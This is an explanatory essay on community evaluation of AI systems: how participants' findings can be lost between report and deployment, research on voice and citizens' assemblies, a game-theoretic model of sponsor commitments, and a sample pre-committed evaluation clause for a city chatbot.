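# Making community evaluation of AI count: the commitments that separate participatory verification from legitimacy theatre

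## What community evaluation of AI is and how its results can be lost

Community evaluation is the testing or judging of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by the people it affects, or by groups that speak for them, rather than by its developer alone. The system may be a chatbot used worldwide or a program that ranks applications for city housing. The sponsor is the company or agency that controls the system and receives the results. It usually also decides what to do about them, and it can decide to do nothing.

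The evaluators may be everyday users, residents of a district where an agency wants to install smart cameras, speakers of a language that nobody on the development team speaks, disabled people, or advocacy groups. Some rank pairs of chatbot answers. Others write test questions from their own experience, report harms after the system is released, or meet over several days to deliberate on a rule for the system. Their results may go to a developer's policy team, a government purchasing office, or a university researcher who built a tool for a charity. These recipients differ in what they can change. A researcher can retrain a small model herself, while a city that rents software can only ask the vendor to do it.

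A community evaluation is participatory verification when its results can change what the sponsor deploys and outsiders can check whether they did. In legitimacy theatre, the sponsor presents the process as giving people a say, but the results cannot change the decision. Participants may not be able to tell which one they are attending, because the workshop, the questions and the gift card can be the same in both.

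### From a finding to a changed system

Suppose a city buys a chatbot from a vendor to answer questions about housing benefit. Twelve disabled residents test it for an afternoon and repeatedly find the same fault: when a user writes that the city has refused her claim, the chatbot tells her to file a new one. It should tell her to appeal, because in this city a successful appeal covers the missed months and a new claim does not. The residents' finding now has to pass through six steps, and it can be lost at any of them.

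1. Recorded. Someone must write the finding down in a form that a developer can act on. The facilitator's summary reads "residents want clearer language about refusals", and the appeal has vanished.
2. Accepted. The sponsor must agree that this is a fault and that fixing it is its job. The city's lawyer decides that telling people to appeal amounts to legal advice.
3. Written into a rule or a training target (the behaviour that training is meant to produce). The city accepts the finding, but the vendor's new rule only tells the chatbot to be supportive after a refusal.
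4. Trained in. The rule does mention appeals, but the engineers add only a handful of examples to the training data. The chatbot goes on recommending new claims whenever a user words the question oddly.
5. Deployed. The retrained model gives the right advice in the vendor's tests. The city keeps running the old one because the upgrade costs extra.
6. Still present in the next version. The city installs the upgrade. A year later the vendor switches to a newer underlying model, and nobody carries the appeal examples over.

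Nobody in the example acts in bad faith, though a sponsor may have reasons to want a finding to disappear. Unless somebody records what happens to the finding at each step, the residents cannot tell where it was lost.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with ten people who work on AI systems, nearly half of whom described difficulty getting their organisation to act on findings it already had. In one case, which was a failure at acceptance, a practitioner had identified significant risks for a vulnerable group, but management worried only about bad press.

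Findings can also be built into a working system and then lost when the system falls out of use. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, interviewed five researchers who had experience with participatory projects. Three said that the algorithms they had made for nonprofits were no longer in use after the hand-over, because the researchers had moved to other universities or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. Some partners kept other benefits, such as funding or new data practices. A sample of five people from the interviewers' own professional networks cannot show how often this happens, but the causes are ordinary enough that it is probably not rare.

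### Five outcomes

A finding from a community evaluation can lead to five outcomes. The weakest is *report only*, where somebody files or publishes the results and the system stays as it was. A *changed written rule* means the sponsor has amended a document that governs the system, such as a content policy or a behaviour specification, which is a developer's written account of how its model should act. *Changed training* means the developer has put the finding into the examples or the scoring from which the model learns. *Changed deployed behaviour* means the system people use acts differently. *System withdrawn* means the sponsor has taken the system out of service or dropped it before launch.

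These outcomes do not have to come in order. The vendor in the example could change the chatbot's behaviour without further training, by adding an instruction that the model receives before every conversation. The city could switch the chatbot off without amending any rules.

The gap between a changed rule and changed behaviour deserves the most care, because a sponsor can publish a changed rule almost immediately. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a real rule change. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with its behaviour specification, the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. But the Model Spec is a statement of *intended* behaviour, as OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, and a shared framework for training,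 evaluation and governance, so whether a model follows it has to be measured separately.

OpenAI had made that measurement for an earlier edition. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company reported that its models adhered to the document significantly better than its best system of the previous May, with "significant room for growth" remaining. It credited most of the gain to better alignment but said policy updates might explain some of it. An adherence score measures how closely a model follows a document, so a change to either one can raise it. A survey participant who wants to know whether her objection affected ChatGPT would need a before-and-after test of that particular point.

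### Arnstein's ladder

Town planners had this argument long before AI developers did. In the 1960s, US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including urban renewal and Model Cities, called for citizen participation, but officials and residents disagreed bitterly over what that meant. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) argued that participation means power. She had been the Model Cities administration's chief adviser on citizen participation, and she arranged what she had seen on eight rungs, by how much power citizens had over the final plan.

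The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation. Officials use meetings to win support for a plan or to "cure" residents of their attitudes. Arnstein called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. Under consultation, people give opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings. Under placation, they get a few seats on a board, where the established members can outvote them, or they advise while officials keep the right to judge the advice. Citizens first gain real power under partnership, where they can negotiate. They gain more under delegated power, where they hold most of the seats, and citizen control, where they run the programme.

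Two of Arnstein's cases explain why she ranked consultation so low. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, the organisers of a Model Cities proposal asked a hostile crowd to vote by show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners had assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Consultation improved the Denver plan, but Arnstein objected that it comes with no assurance of doing so. If the planners had not listened, the residents would have had no means of making them.

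Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that the real world might have 150 rungs with less distinct divisions between them. The ladder also leaves out the obstacles on each side, from racism and paternalism among officials to the difficulty of organising a representative group among people with good reason for distrust. AI adds a limit that she had no reason to consider. Officials who give residents control over a playground can then build it, but a developer who gives the public full control over a rule may still fail to train a model that follows it.

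### Participation washing

"Participation washing" is researchers' term for claiming credit for participation without sharing influence. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warned machine-learning developers against it and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Participation as work includes labelling images for training data and identifying objects in photographs to prove to a website that you are human. Participation as consultation is a short project in which designers ask various groups for their views and then leave. Sloane and colleagues noted that when cities require workshops for a building permit, the workshops can become performative, with experts ignoring the recommendations. Participation as justice means long partnerships aimed at the causes of harm, for instance by giving people a way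 to seek redress. Sloane and colleagues doubted that companies could do this well and called design justice in a corporate setting almost an oxymoron.

Their inclusion of work shows that people can affect a system without having a say in it. An image labeller's clicks change the model, but she has no say in what it is for or on what terms she contributes. A developer who called her labour "participation" would therefore be washing, even though her input made it through every link of the chain. Legitimacy theatre is narrower because it concerns only results that cannot alter the decision. Corsi, Melis and colleagues add a motive in *From inclusion to illusion*: ethical initiatives can serve as branding, which signals trustworthiness and takes less effort than changing practice. This suspicion is old. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on the opportunities and challenges of participatory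 AI, begins its section on the history of participation with the words of a French poster from May 1968, which conjugates "to participate" through every person until the last line, "they profit". Arnstein had used the same poster.

### Grading the transfer of power

Arnstein wrote about neighbourhood programmes, whereas *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale for AI developers, regulators and AI systems themselves. The scale, called Democracy Levels, is modelled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. It grades how much power over a given type of decision has passed from a "unilateral authority" (here, usually the sponsor) to a democratic process, such as an assembly of randomly selected citizens.

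| Level | What the democratic process does | What the sponsor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Decide alone |
| L1 | Informs: it produces recommendations | Choose the question, interpret the answer, ignore it |
| L2 | Specifies: it produces a decision ready to implement | Amend or veto, but only by a procedure or criteria set beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | Refuse only what is infeasible or outside the agreed remit |
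| L4 | Binds, and starts automatically when a set condition occurs, such as a planned release | The same as at L3, without control over when the process starts |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Act within a system of checks and balances |

The step from L1 to L2 matters most for evaluation because the sponsor can no longer wait to see the answer before deciding how to respond. Ovadya and colleagues illustrated this step with Collective Constitutional AI, a project of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a model that it deployed. Ovadya and colleagues rated the project as arguably L1. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed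 in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

One sponsor can have processes at several levels. Meta's Oversight Board regularly issues binding rulings on the company's decisions about individual posts, and Ovadya and colleagues put it at L4 for that work. The Board's non-binding advice on Meta's broader policies is L1, as are Meta's Community Forums, which consult members of the public on AI.

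A process can be at a high level and still be poor. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, by whether participants are representative and informed, whether the sponsor can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. The Oversight Board, for example, has real power over posts but was not designed to represent Meta's users. The levels do not predict outcomes either. The American public's one clause reached a deployed model through a process at L1, while a decision at L3 could fail because a model does not learn it well. A claim that people had a say therefore needs both the level, which describes what the sponsor gave up beforehand, and the five outcomes, which describe what happened afterwards.

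### How common mere consultation is

This is the normal case in every survey of the question. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) covers 80 research articles that reported using participatory methods. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface. Only 8 let them influence the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 let them influence the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds. None let participants rule out AI as a solution, so withdrawal was excluded from the start. In 68 projects, researchers asked people for their preferences or values, and in 57 of those they asked only once. People consulted only once have no occasion to notice that a later version has dropped what they asked for.

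Those projects were run by people who cared enough about participation to publish on it. Participation seems more limited in commercial practice. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, the study behind the ten interviews above, also surveyed 130 AI practitioners. Of these, 28% said that their system affected the general public, and 4% said that they had involved the public. For affected people who do not use the system themselves, the figures were 32% and 11%. Being affected made no significant difference to whether a group was involved. Practitioners mostly brought in outsiders to test prototypes or usability, when the main features already existed. *The urban right to AI* (2026) links such late involvement to tokenism, because people who join after the objectives and datasets are fixed have little power over the basic choices. The practitioners had answered a call that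 mentioned stakeholder involvement, so the survey probably overstates how much the industry involves stakeholders.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), the newest collection, catalogues 131 participatory AI projects. It includes a project only if public documents describe a way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions. This excludes most mere consultation, so the count of 6 public consultations against 39 community-led projects is weak evidence that consultation is rare. The catalogue is more useful for showing where participation happens. People take part in evaluation in 57 projects, in model training in 16 and in model development in 9. Even in this favourable selection, people evaluate systems far more often than they help train or develop them, so they depend on the developer to build their judgements into the model.

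Governments that consult on AI policy have a similar record. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), the United States, Colombia and Australia all invited comments and acknowledged receiving them, but the United States and Colombia published nothing showing how officials had responded. Case studies in *Participatory AI* (2025), drawn from manufacturing, farming, education and creative work, found that participants' gains were fragile when they depended on a single project or on the technology provider's goodwill.

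## Why consulting people and ignoring them can pay, and what a commitment changes

A sponsor's goodwill is a weak guarantee that it will act on the results of a consultation, because it can gain from consulting people even if it ignores them. People tend to think better of a decision when the decision-maker has asked for their opinion. Psychologists call the chance to give an opinion *voice*, and in their tests some of its effect remains even when the opinion could not have changed anything.

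### Voice without influence

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had 179 students work towards a goal set by an experimenter. Some students could give their views before the experimenter decided on the goal, others only after it was final, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who could not speak. Students who could give their views also felt more in control, and this feeling explained part, but not all, of the effect.

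The usual explanation for the remainder is that being asked feels respectful. People judge a procedure partly by how the person in charge treats them, and a request for their opinion suggests that they count. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviewed the research since the 1970s and called procedural fairness a double-edged sword. A judge who hears both sides can keep the losing side's cooperation, which is good if the judgment is sound, but a company can win the same cooperation by consulting people about a decision it has already made.

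But being asked also raises hopes. Robert Folger's *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977) examined how voice and improvement together affect people's sense of unfair treatment. Later researchers use "frustration effect" for the resentment people feel when they speak up and then see nothing improve. A money game devised by the political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, and recounted in Van Dijk and Lefevere's *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2022), produced something similar. A decision-maker who was secretly working with the researchers divided $20 between himself and each player, always keeping $17 and handing over $3. Players who had a chance to speak first thought him less fair, and were less satisfied, than players who had none.

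So voice without influence helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, possibly because the man with the $20 visibly kept whatever he didn't give away, whereas the students had no such reason to suspect the experimenter. If so, commercial sponsors should worry, because participants can usually see what a company saves by ignoring them.

### When a government rejects its citizens' advice

Two survey experiments on citizens' assemblies come closer to community evaluation. In these assemblies, randomly selected people hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. The experiments measured how people outside an assembly, not its members, react when they learn what happened to its recommendations.

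Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week. Each respondent then read an invented account of how the country had decided against their view. The researchers wanted only losers because winners tend to accept a decision however it is made. A third read about a decision made without an assembly. Another third read that an assembly had opposed their view and that the final decision followed its advice. The rest read that the assembly had agreed with them, but that parliament or the voters in a referendum had overruled it.

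In a survey, Van Dijk and Lefevere showed 3,102 people in Flanders, in northern Belgium, invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government had spent an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, an assembly of 50 citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without an assembly. The researchers drew the measures at random from a list of eight, so the merits of any particular measure could not explain the results.

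| Effect of holding an assembly, compared with not holding one | Advice followed | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland: fairness of the process (0 to 10) | +0.96 | +0.45 |
| Ireland: willingness to accept the decision (0 to 10) | +0.58 | no clear effect |
| Flanders: fairness of the process (1 to 7) | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Flanders: willingness to accept the decision (1 to 7) | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Flanders: trust in the government on transport (1 to 7) | +0.20 | −0.26 |
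| Flanders: general trust in the government (1 to 7) | no clear effect | −0.24 |

In the experiments, following the advice worked better than rejecting it. The results differ on whether a government that intends to reject the advice would do better not to ask. In Flanders it would have, but in Ireland, people who lost even though the assembly was on their side still found the process slightly fairer than people who read about no assembly. However, the Irish result averages over decisions by parliament and by referendum. A sponsor that consults people and then decides for itself is more like a parliament, and when parliament overruled the assembly, the gain in perceived fairness was only 0.31 points and could have been chance.

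A difference between the countries seems to me a likelier explanation for the disagreement than the fact that every Irish respondent had lost, but this is only a guess. The Flemish data do not fit the second explanation. Rejection made the process look less fair to Flemish respondents whether or not they liked the measures the government chose instead, and their willingness to accept the decision seemed to drop furthest when they disliked those measures.

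Ireland has held several national assemblies, and its governments have acted on some of their proposals but not others, so Irish people may expect less.

Assemblies often don't get everything they recommend. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite a count of 55 assemblies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which about four in ten had all their recommendations implemented, five in ten had some and one in ten had none. In Flanders, a government that adopted one of the two measures also did 0.15 to 0.32 points worse than one that never asked. The researchers had not planned this comparison as a formal test and treat it cautiously.

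### What public trust can measure

These results make trust a poor measure of whether a process had any influence. Trust can rise even when people speak too late to affect the decision, and after a rejection it can fall or stay the same. A sponsor that reports high participant satisfaction may have run a good evaluation, or may only have treated participants politely.

Timing makes this worse, because sponsors often hand out a questionnaire at the end of a workshop, before anyone knows what will happen to the findings. The answers can show whether the facilitator was courteous and the questions were clear, but not whether participants influenced the sponsor's decision. A survey a year later could come closer if someone has told the participants what the sponsor did. Respondents in both experiments were told whether the government had followed the advice. Outside an experiment, people may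 read about a consultation in a press release and never learn that the advice was rejected.

Even people who hear about an assembly may not remember it. In Ireland, 22% of respondents could not correctly say, a few questions later, whether the story they had read involved an assembly. Among those who had read about one, 34% could not recall its recommendation. The main results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered everything, so the forgetting does not invalidate the experiment. But it suggests that a sponsor who ignores an assembly runs little risk of the public remembering what it recommended.

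The score also depends on who is asked. In Germann and colleagues' data, an assembly improved ratings of the process among people with little trust in politicians. People with high trust rated the process about the same with or without an assembly, even when the decision followed its advice. The same evaluation could therefore look like a success in a neighbourhood where trust is low and a waste of money in one where it is high.

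Public approval also doesn't settle how much power a process should have. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, by Bächtiger and co-authors, reports identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, in which people found citizens' assemblies moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them real power. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large assembly or a large majority for its recommendations. People who had taken part in an assembly were more willing to give it power. A sponsor could reasonably cite the general reluctance as a reason to keep its process advisory, but people who prefer advice to binding decisions have not agreed that the sponsor can ignore the advice.

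A fall in trust is still worth investigating, and participants who feel insulted will not come back. But to find out whether an evaluation had influence, somebody has to trace its findings to changes in the system.

### Commitment, cheap talk and costly signals

Before an evaluation begins, participants cannot yet trace any changes to their input. They have only the sponsor's word that it will listen, and they must decide whether to trust it enough to give up an afternoon. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem of credibility in other settings, from nuclear deterrence to job interviews.

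The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously. Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. Companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a company that no court could force to repay it. A sponsor that keeps complete freedom to ignore an evaluation is like a borrower whom nobody can sue, because others have little reason to rely on its promises even if it fully intends to keep them.

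Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, was more interested in people who bind themselves against their own later weakness. In his *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song but knows that it will lure him to his death. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release, and he stops their ears with wax so that they cannot hear the song. A developer may be just as sincere when it invites disabled users to test a product in spring, then find in autumn that fixing the problems would delay the launch. It then needs someone else to hold it to its commitment, preferably someone who does not profit from the launch.

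Without anything of this kind, "we will listen" is what economists call cheap talk, a message that takes no money or effort to send and that nobody can enforce. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out when such messages can be informative. In their best-known example, one person knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a second person must choose an action to match it. The first person wants the action to be somewhat higher than the number. If she wants it only slightly higher, she can credibly say roughly where the number lies. If she wants it higher by 0.25 or more, the listener can learn nothing from her, because she would exaggerate whatever the number was.

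The promise to listen fails for a similar reason. A sponsor that means to act on the results and one that only wants publicity both want people to take part, so both will promise to listen. Residents therefore can't use the promise to tell them apart.

A signal can separate the sincere from the insincere if it is harder for the insincere to send. Michael Spence showed this for education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. They pay 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else. Suppose also that the effort of getting that schooling is as bad as losing 1.5 in pay for the less productive, but only 0.75 for the productive. Only the productive will find the extra pay of 1 worth the effort, so the diploma identifies them even if they learned nothing useful at school.

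A penalty for ignoring an evaluation can work in the same way at less expense. Spence's productive workers have to pay for their diplomas, but a sponsor that agrees to a penalty for ignoring the results pays nothing as long as it keeps its word.

### A model of the sponsor's choice

A commitment device is an arrangement, fixed before anyone knows the results, that makes ignoring them costly or impossible. A small model shows when a sponsor would accept such a device and what it would then do. It needs six quantities, all measured in the same units, such as millions of dollars:

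- *g* is what the sponsor gains from running the process, for instance in publicity or goodwill, after paying for the process itself.
- *h* is the probability that the result demands a fix.
- *c* is the cost of the fix.
- *v* is what the fix is worth to the sponsor for its own sake.
- *q* is the probability that outsiders detect it when the sponsor ignores the result.
- *L* is what the sponsor then loses.

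Suppose the result does show that a fix is needed. A sponsor that acts gets *v* − *c*, the value of the fix minus its cost. A sponsor that ignores the result loses *L* with probability *q*, an expected penalty of *qL*. The sponsor therefore acts if *v* + *qL* ≥ *c*.

Before the evaluation, the sponsor knows that it will choose the better of the two options if a fix turns out to be necessary. Joining is therefore worth *g* + *h* · max(*v* − *c*, −*qL*). Staying out is worth zero, so the sponsor joins if this sum is positive.

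To illustrate the model with invented numbers, let *h* = 0.5, *c* = 5 and *g* = 2. A sincere sponsor values the fix at 6, slightly more than it costs. A cosmetic sponsor values it at 0 and wants only the gain from having run the process.

| Conditions | Sincere sponsor (*v* = 6) | Cosmetic sponsor (*v* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Joins and acts (2.5) | Joins and ignores the result (2) |
| *L* = 8, *q* = 1 | Joins and acts (2.5) | Stays out (joining would be worth −0.5) |
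| *L* = 8, *q* = 0.3 | Joins and acts (2.5) | Joins and ignores the result (0.8) |
| *L* = 8, *q* = 1, and *g* raised to 4 | Joins and acts (4.5) | Joins and acts (1.5) |

With no penalty, both sponsors run the process, and residents cannot tell them apart until it is over. The sincere sponsor earns 2 from the process and, in half of all cases, another 1 from the fix, for an average of 2.5. The cosmetic sponsor earns 2 from the process and does not act on the report.

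If ignoring a fault is sure to be detected and carries a penalty of 8, the cosmetic sponsor would rather pay 5 to fix a fault that comes to light than lose 8. This would happen half the time, so fixes would cost 2.5 on average. The process brings in only 2, so the cosmetic sponsor stays out. The penalty doesn't affect the sincere sponsor, which was going to fix the fault anyway.

If outsiders detect only three in ten ignored results, the expected penalty falls to 2.4, which is less than the cost of the fix. The cosmetic sponsor therefore runs the process, ignores the result and still comes out ahead by 0.8. It can also advertise that it has accepted a penalty of 8.

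### Screening out and forcing

Under full detection, the cosmetic sponsor's response depends on whether *g* exceeds *h*(*c* − *v*), the chance of having to make a fix multiplied by the sponsor's net cost of making it. That average cost is 2.5 here. When the process brings in 2, the device screens the sponsor out, and when it brings in 4, the device forces the sponsor to act, because the publicity is worth more than the average cost of the fixes it does not want.

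Under screening, only sponsors that intend to act will join, so the public can infer something about a sponsor's motives from its joining, much as employers infer ability from a diploma in Spence's model. But screening does nothing for people who have to use the cosmetic sponsor's product, which nobody tests or repairs. Forcing gets the product repaired but reveals nothing about motives, since both kinds of sponsor join. A resident whose benefit claim depends on a chatbot would presumably prefer the repair to learning the sponsor's motives.

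A city that prefers forcing can make participation more valuable, for example by favouring vendors that accept the device. It could also remove the option of staying out. The cosmetic sponsor would then make the fix even with *g* at 2 and end up with a payoff of −0.5.

Forcing can also hold a sincere sponsor to its word. Suppose the fix costs 9 instead of 5 because it would delay a launch. The sincere sponsor values the fix at 6, so it would now rather ignore the result, but a certain penalty of 8 makes it go ahead. If the fix cost 15, the sponsor would pay the penalty and leave the fault in place. A sponsor with enough at stake will sometimes do this, so where the harm is too serious to allow it, only an arrangement that takes the decision away from the sponsor is enough.

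Detection and penalty enter the model only as a product, *qL*, so doubling either has the same effect. Once the cosmetic sponsor has joined, it acts only if the expected penalty is at least 5. With *L* at 8, outsiders have to detect at least 62.5% of ignored results. If they detect only 30%, *L* has to be almost 17, and if they detect none, no penalty is large enough.

Sponsors can easily announce a large penalty, but detecting that a finding has disappeared takes work. Several of the six steps at which this can happen are inside the company, so to check them outsiders need access to the model, the original finding and a test that would show the difference.

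The experiments on voice give a rough idea of these quantities when the only penalty the sponsor faces is public disapproval. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that letting people speak made a procedure seem fairer even when they could not influence the outcome, so *g* can be positive. The Flemish respondents trusted a government less when it rejected its assembly's advice, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The forgetfulness of the Irish respondents suggests that *q* is low too. These results cannot be converted into dollars, but they point in the same direction as the first row of the table, where the sponsor gains by consulting people and ignoring them.

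### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that the sponsor has no control over the evaluation. Real sponsors often write the questions, and a cosmetic sponsor can choose ones whose answers are easy to act on. It might ask residents about the chatbot's greeting but not about its advice on appeals. If a fix costs 1 instead of 5, the cosmetic sponsor joins even when detection is certain and the penalty is 8. It then makes every fix and earns 1.5, with a perfect record of following the public's recommendations. It can also earn 1.5 by keeping the questions that lead to costly fixes and making the test so easy to pass that it finds a fault only one time in ten. High uptake therefore means little unless we know who chose the questions.

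Consulting people and then ignoring them need not involve bad faith. Even the research projects covered in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* let participants shape the interface far more often than the system's purpose. Interfaces are usually cheaper to change than purposes, and even well-meaning researchers have limited budgets.

A cosmetic sponsor can also usually gain something without making a commitment, by running an ordinary consultation with no penalty attached. Suppose the public gives credit worth 4 for an evaluation with a commitment and 2 for one without. The cosmetic sponsor would earn 1.5 from the first, after paying for fixes, and 2 from the second, so it chooses the second and is not bound to fix anything. The sincere sponsor still prefers the commitment, which earns it 4.5 rather than 2.5. Commitments therefore work better if journalists, regulators and customers give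 less credit for consultations without them.

Unlike Schelling's borrowers, an AI developer can try to keep its promise and fail. It may retrain a model on the residents' examples and find that the fault is still there. If outsiders count a failed fix as an ignored result, even a sincere sponsor takes a risk by joining. With *g* at 2, a penalty of 8 and certain detection, joining is worth 1.8 to a sincere sponsor if one fix in ten fails. If four in ten fail, joining is worth −0.3 and it stays out as well. A developer can avoid some of this risk by promising things it fully controls, such as switching a feature off if the fault persists in a second test.

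The least realistic assumption may be that the sponsor is a single person. In a company, the communications team benefits from the publicity, the product team pays for the fix and the legal department handles the penalty. Suppose the company as a whole is sincere and values the fix at 6, but the product manager has to pay 5 from her own budget. She gets no credit for the improvement and the penalty doesn't come out of her budget, so she ignores the result. Everyone involved has made a sensible decision, but with certain detection and a penalty of 8, the company loses 2 on an evaluation from which it expected to gain 2.5.

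This would explain why practitioners in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* struggled to get their own organisations to act on findings they already had. A larger penalty might not help them if it never affects the person who pays for the fix.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster revised his earlier comparison between Ulysses and constitutions, because the people who write a constitution are often trying to bind others. Corporate commitments can work the same way. A policy team that promises to act on an evaluation is mostly binding engineers, who may have had no say in the promise, and managers not yet hired. The company is more likely to keep the promise if it sets aside engineering time before the evaluation begins and names the person responsible for using it.

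The model also covers only one evaluation, and a sponsor that expects to face the same residents again has more to lose by ignoring them.

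## Promises made before the results are known

No one can show that a sponsor broke a promise to "listen", because almost anything the sponsor does afterwards counts as listening. A sponsor can be penalized for ignoring an evaluation only if it says beforehand what it will do about the results, precisely enough that residents could later show it failed to do it.

### The parts of a promise

Suppose the city with the housing-benefit chatbot tells residents that it will "act on the findings". Residents need to know six more things before they can hold the city to that promise.

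The *scope* specifies which findings the promise covers. A city can promise to correct a chatbot's wrong advice without promising to give up the chatbot, but it should tell residents this before they spend time arguing for its removal. The *decision rule* specifies which result leads to which action and who must take it. For instance, the head of the benefits office might have to switch the chatbot off if more than a set share of its answers are harmful. The rule also needs a *deadline*, because without one the city could still list a fix as "planned" after three years and not have broken its promise.

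Most sponsors will want to allow exceptions, so the promise should list the *grounds for exception*, such as a conflict with the law, and name *who may invoke them*. A strict list won't help much if that person is the manager whose budget pays for the fix. The *remedy* is what the sponsor owes if it breaks the promise. It could be a payment or the loss of something the sponsor wants, such as permission to launch, and it corresponds to the penalty *L* in the model of the sponsor's choice. Courts and buyers can impose harsher remedies than a sponsor is likely to write for itself.

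### Four forms

Promises with these parts can take several forms, which leave the sponsor different ways out.

| Form | What the sponsor gives up | How it can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Binding vote | The choice between the options on the ballot | Write the options, or set a turnout rule that voters cannot meet |
| Numerical threshold that blocks release | The freedom to launch after a bad result | Make the test easy, or dispute what the score means |
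| Adoption by default unless overridden with reasons | The freedom to let a recommendation lapse | Override often, on vague grounds |
| Budget reserved for fixes | The excuse that there is no money | Spend it on the cheapest findings |

Votes suit matters of preference, and thresholds suit faults that people can count. Adoption by default works for open-ended recommendations because each one takes effect on a fixed date unless somebody refuses it in public, whereas after an ordinary consultation a recommendation has no effect if nobody acts on it.

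A reserved budget forces nobody to act, but it spares the product manager from paying for fixes out of her own budget.

### A model clause

A sponsor can combine all four forms. Suppose the city plans to offer its chatbot in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia for which developers have relatively little training data. Before anyone tests the Tigrinya version, the city signs the following promise.

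1. *Scope.* This promise covers wrong advice and unclear wording in the Tigrinya version. It does not cover the benefit rules or the decision to use a chatbot.
2. *Test.* Before launch, 40 Tigrinya-speaking residents write five questions each. Two housing advisers who read Tigrinya check the 200 answers. An answer is seriously wrong if either adviser finds that following it could cost someone money, a home or a deadline.
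3. *Decision rule.* If more than 10 answers are seriously wrong, the city will not launch until the chatbot passes a test with 200 new questions. If 10 or fewer are, the city may launch once the vendor has corrected them. Where there are several Tigrinya words for a term such as "appeal", the residents choose one by majority vote.
4. *Deadline.* The city publishes the count within 10 working days and completes the corrections within 60 days. It sets aside €40,000 for them before the test.
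5. *Exceptions.* The city may refuse a correction only if it would break the law or put someone in danger.
6. *Who decides.* Only the city's ombudsman, who investigates complaints against it, may grant an exception. The ombudsman must publish reasons within 10 working days of the count, or the correction goes ahead.
7. *Remedy.* If the city launches in breach of this promise, it takes the Tigrinya version offline. If it misses the 60-day deadline, it pays whatever is left of the €40,000 to a Tigrinya-speaking advice service.

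The number of questions matters as much as the limit of 5%. If the questions are independent of one another and typical of what residents would ask, a chatbot that is seriously wrong 10% of the time would pass this 200-question test less than 1% of the time. With 20 questions and one serious error allowed, which is also 5%, the same chatbot would pass 39% of the time. More questions do not help much with a chatbot right at the limit. If its true error rate is 5%, it will fail the 200-question test about four times in ten, and the vendor will have some grounds for calling this bad luck.

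### Facebook's turnout rule

In 2009, Facebook gave its users a vote on new versions of its governing documents, but the result would bind the company only if 30% of active users took part. Turnout never came close to that threshold, so the votes were advisory.

About 0.32% of users had voted when the first ballot closed that April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Roughly three-quarters of those voters preferred the new documents Facebook had proposed, and the company said it would treat the result as valid despite the low turnout. It also said it would consider lowering the turnout threshold, ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported. Some researchers were already calling the vote "democracy theatre", a phrase quoted in ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

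Facebook held its second vote in June 2012 without lowering the threshold. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) put the turnout at 342,632 of 900 million users. That November, Facebook proposed further changes, including an end to the votes. The Daily Dot reported that more than 20,000 user comments then triggered a third vote.

| Vote | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Votes cast | How many times more it needed |
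|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 60 million | over 600,000 | nearly 100 |
| June 2012 | 270 million | 342,632 | about 790 |
| December 2012 | about 300 million | 668,872 | about 450 |

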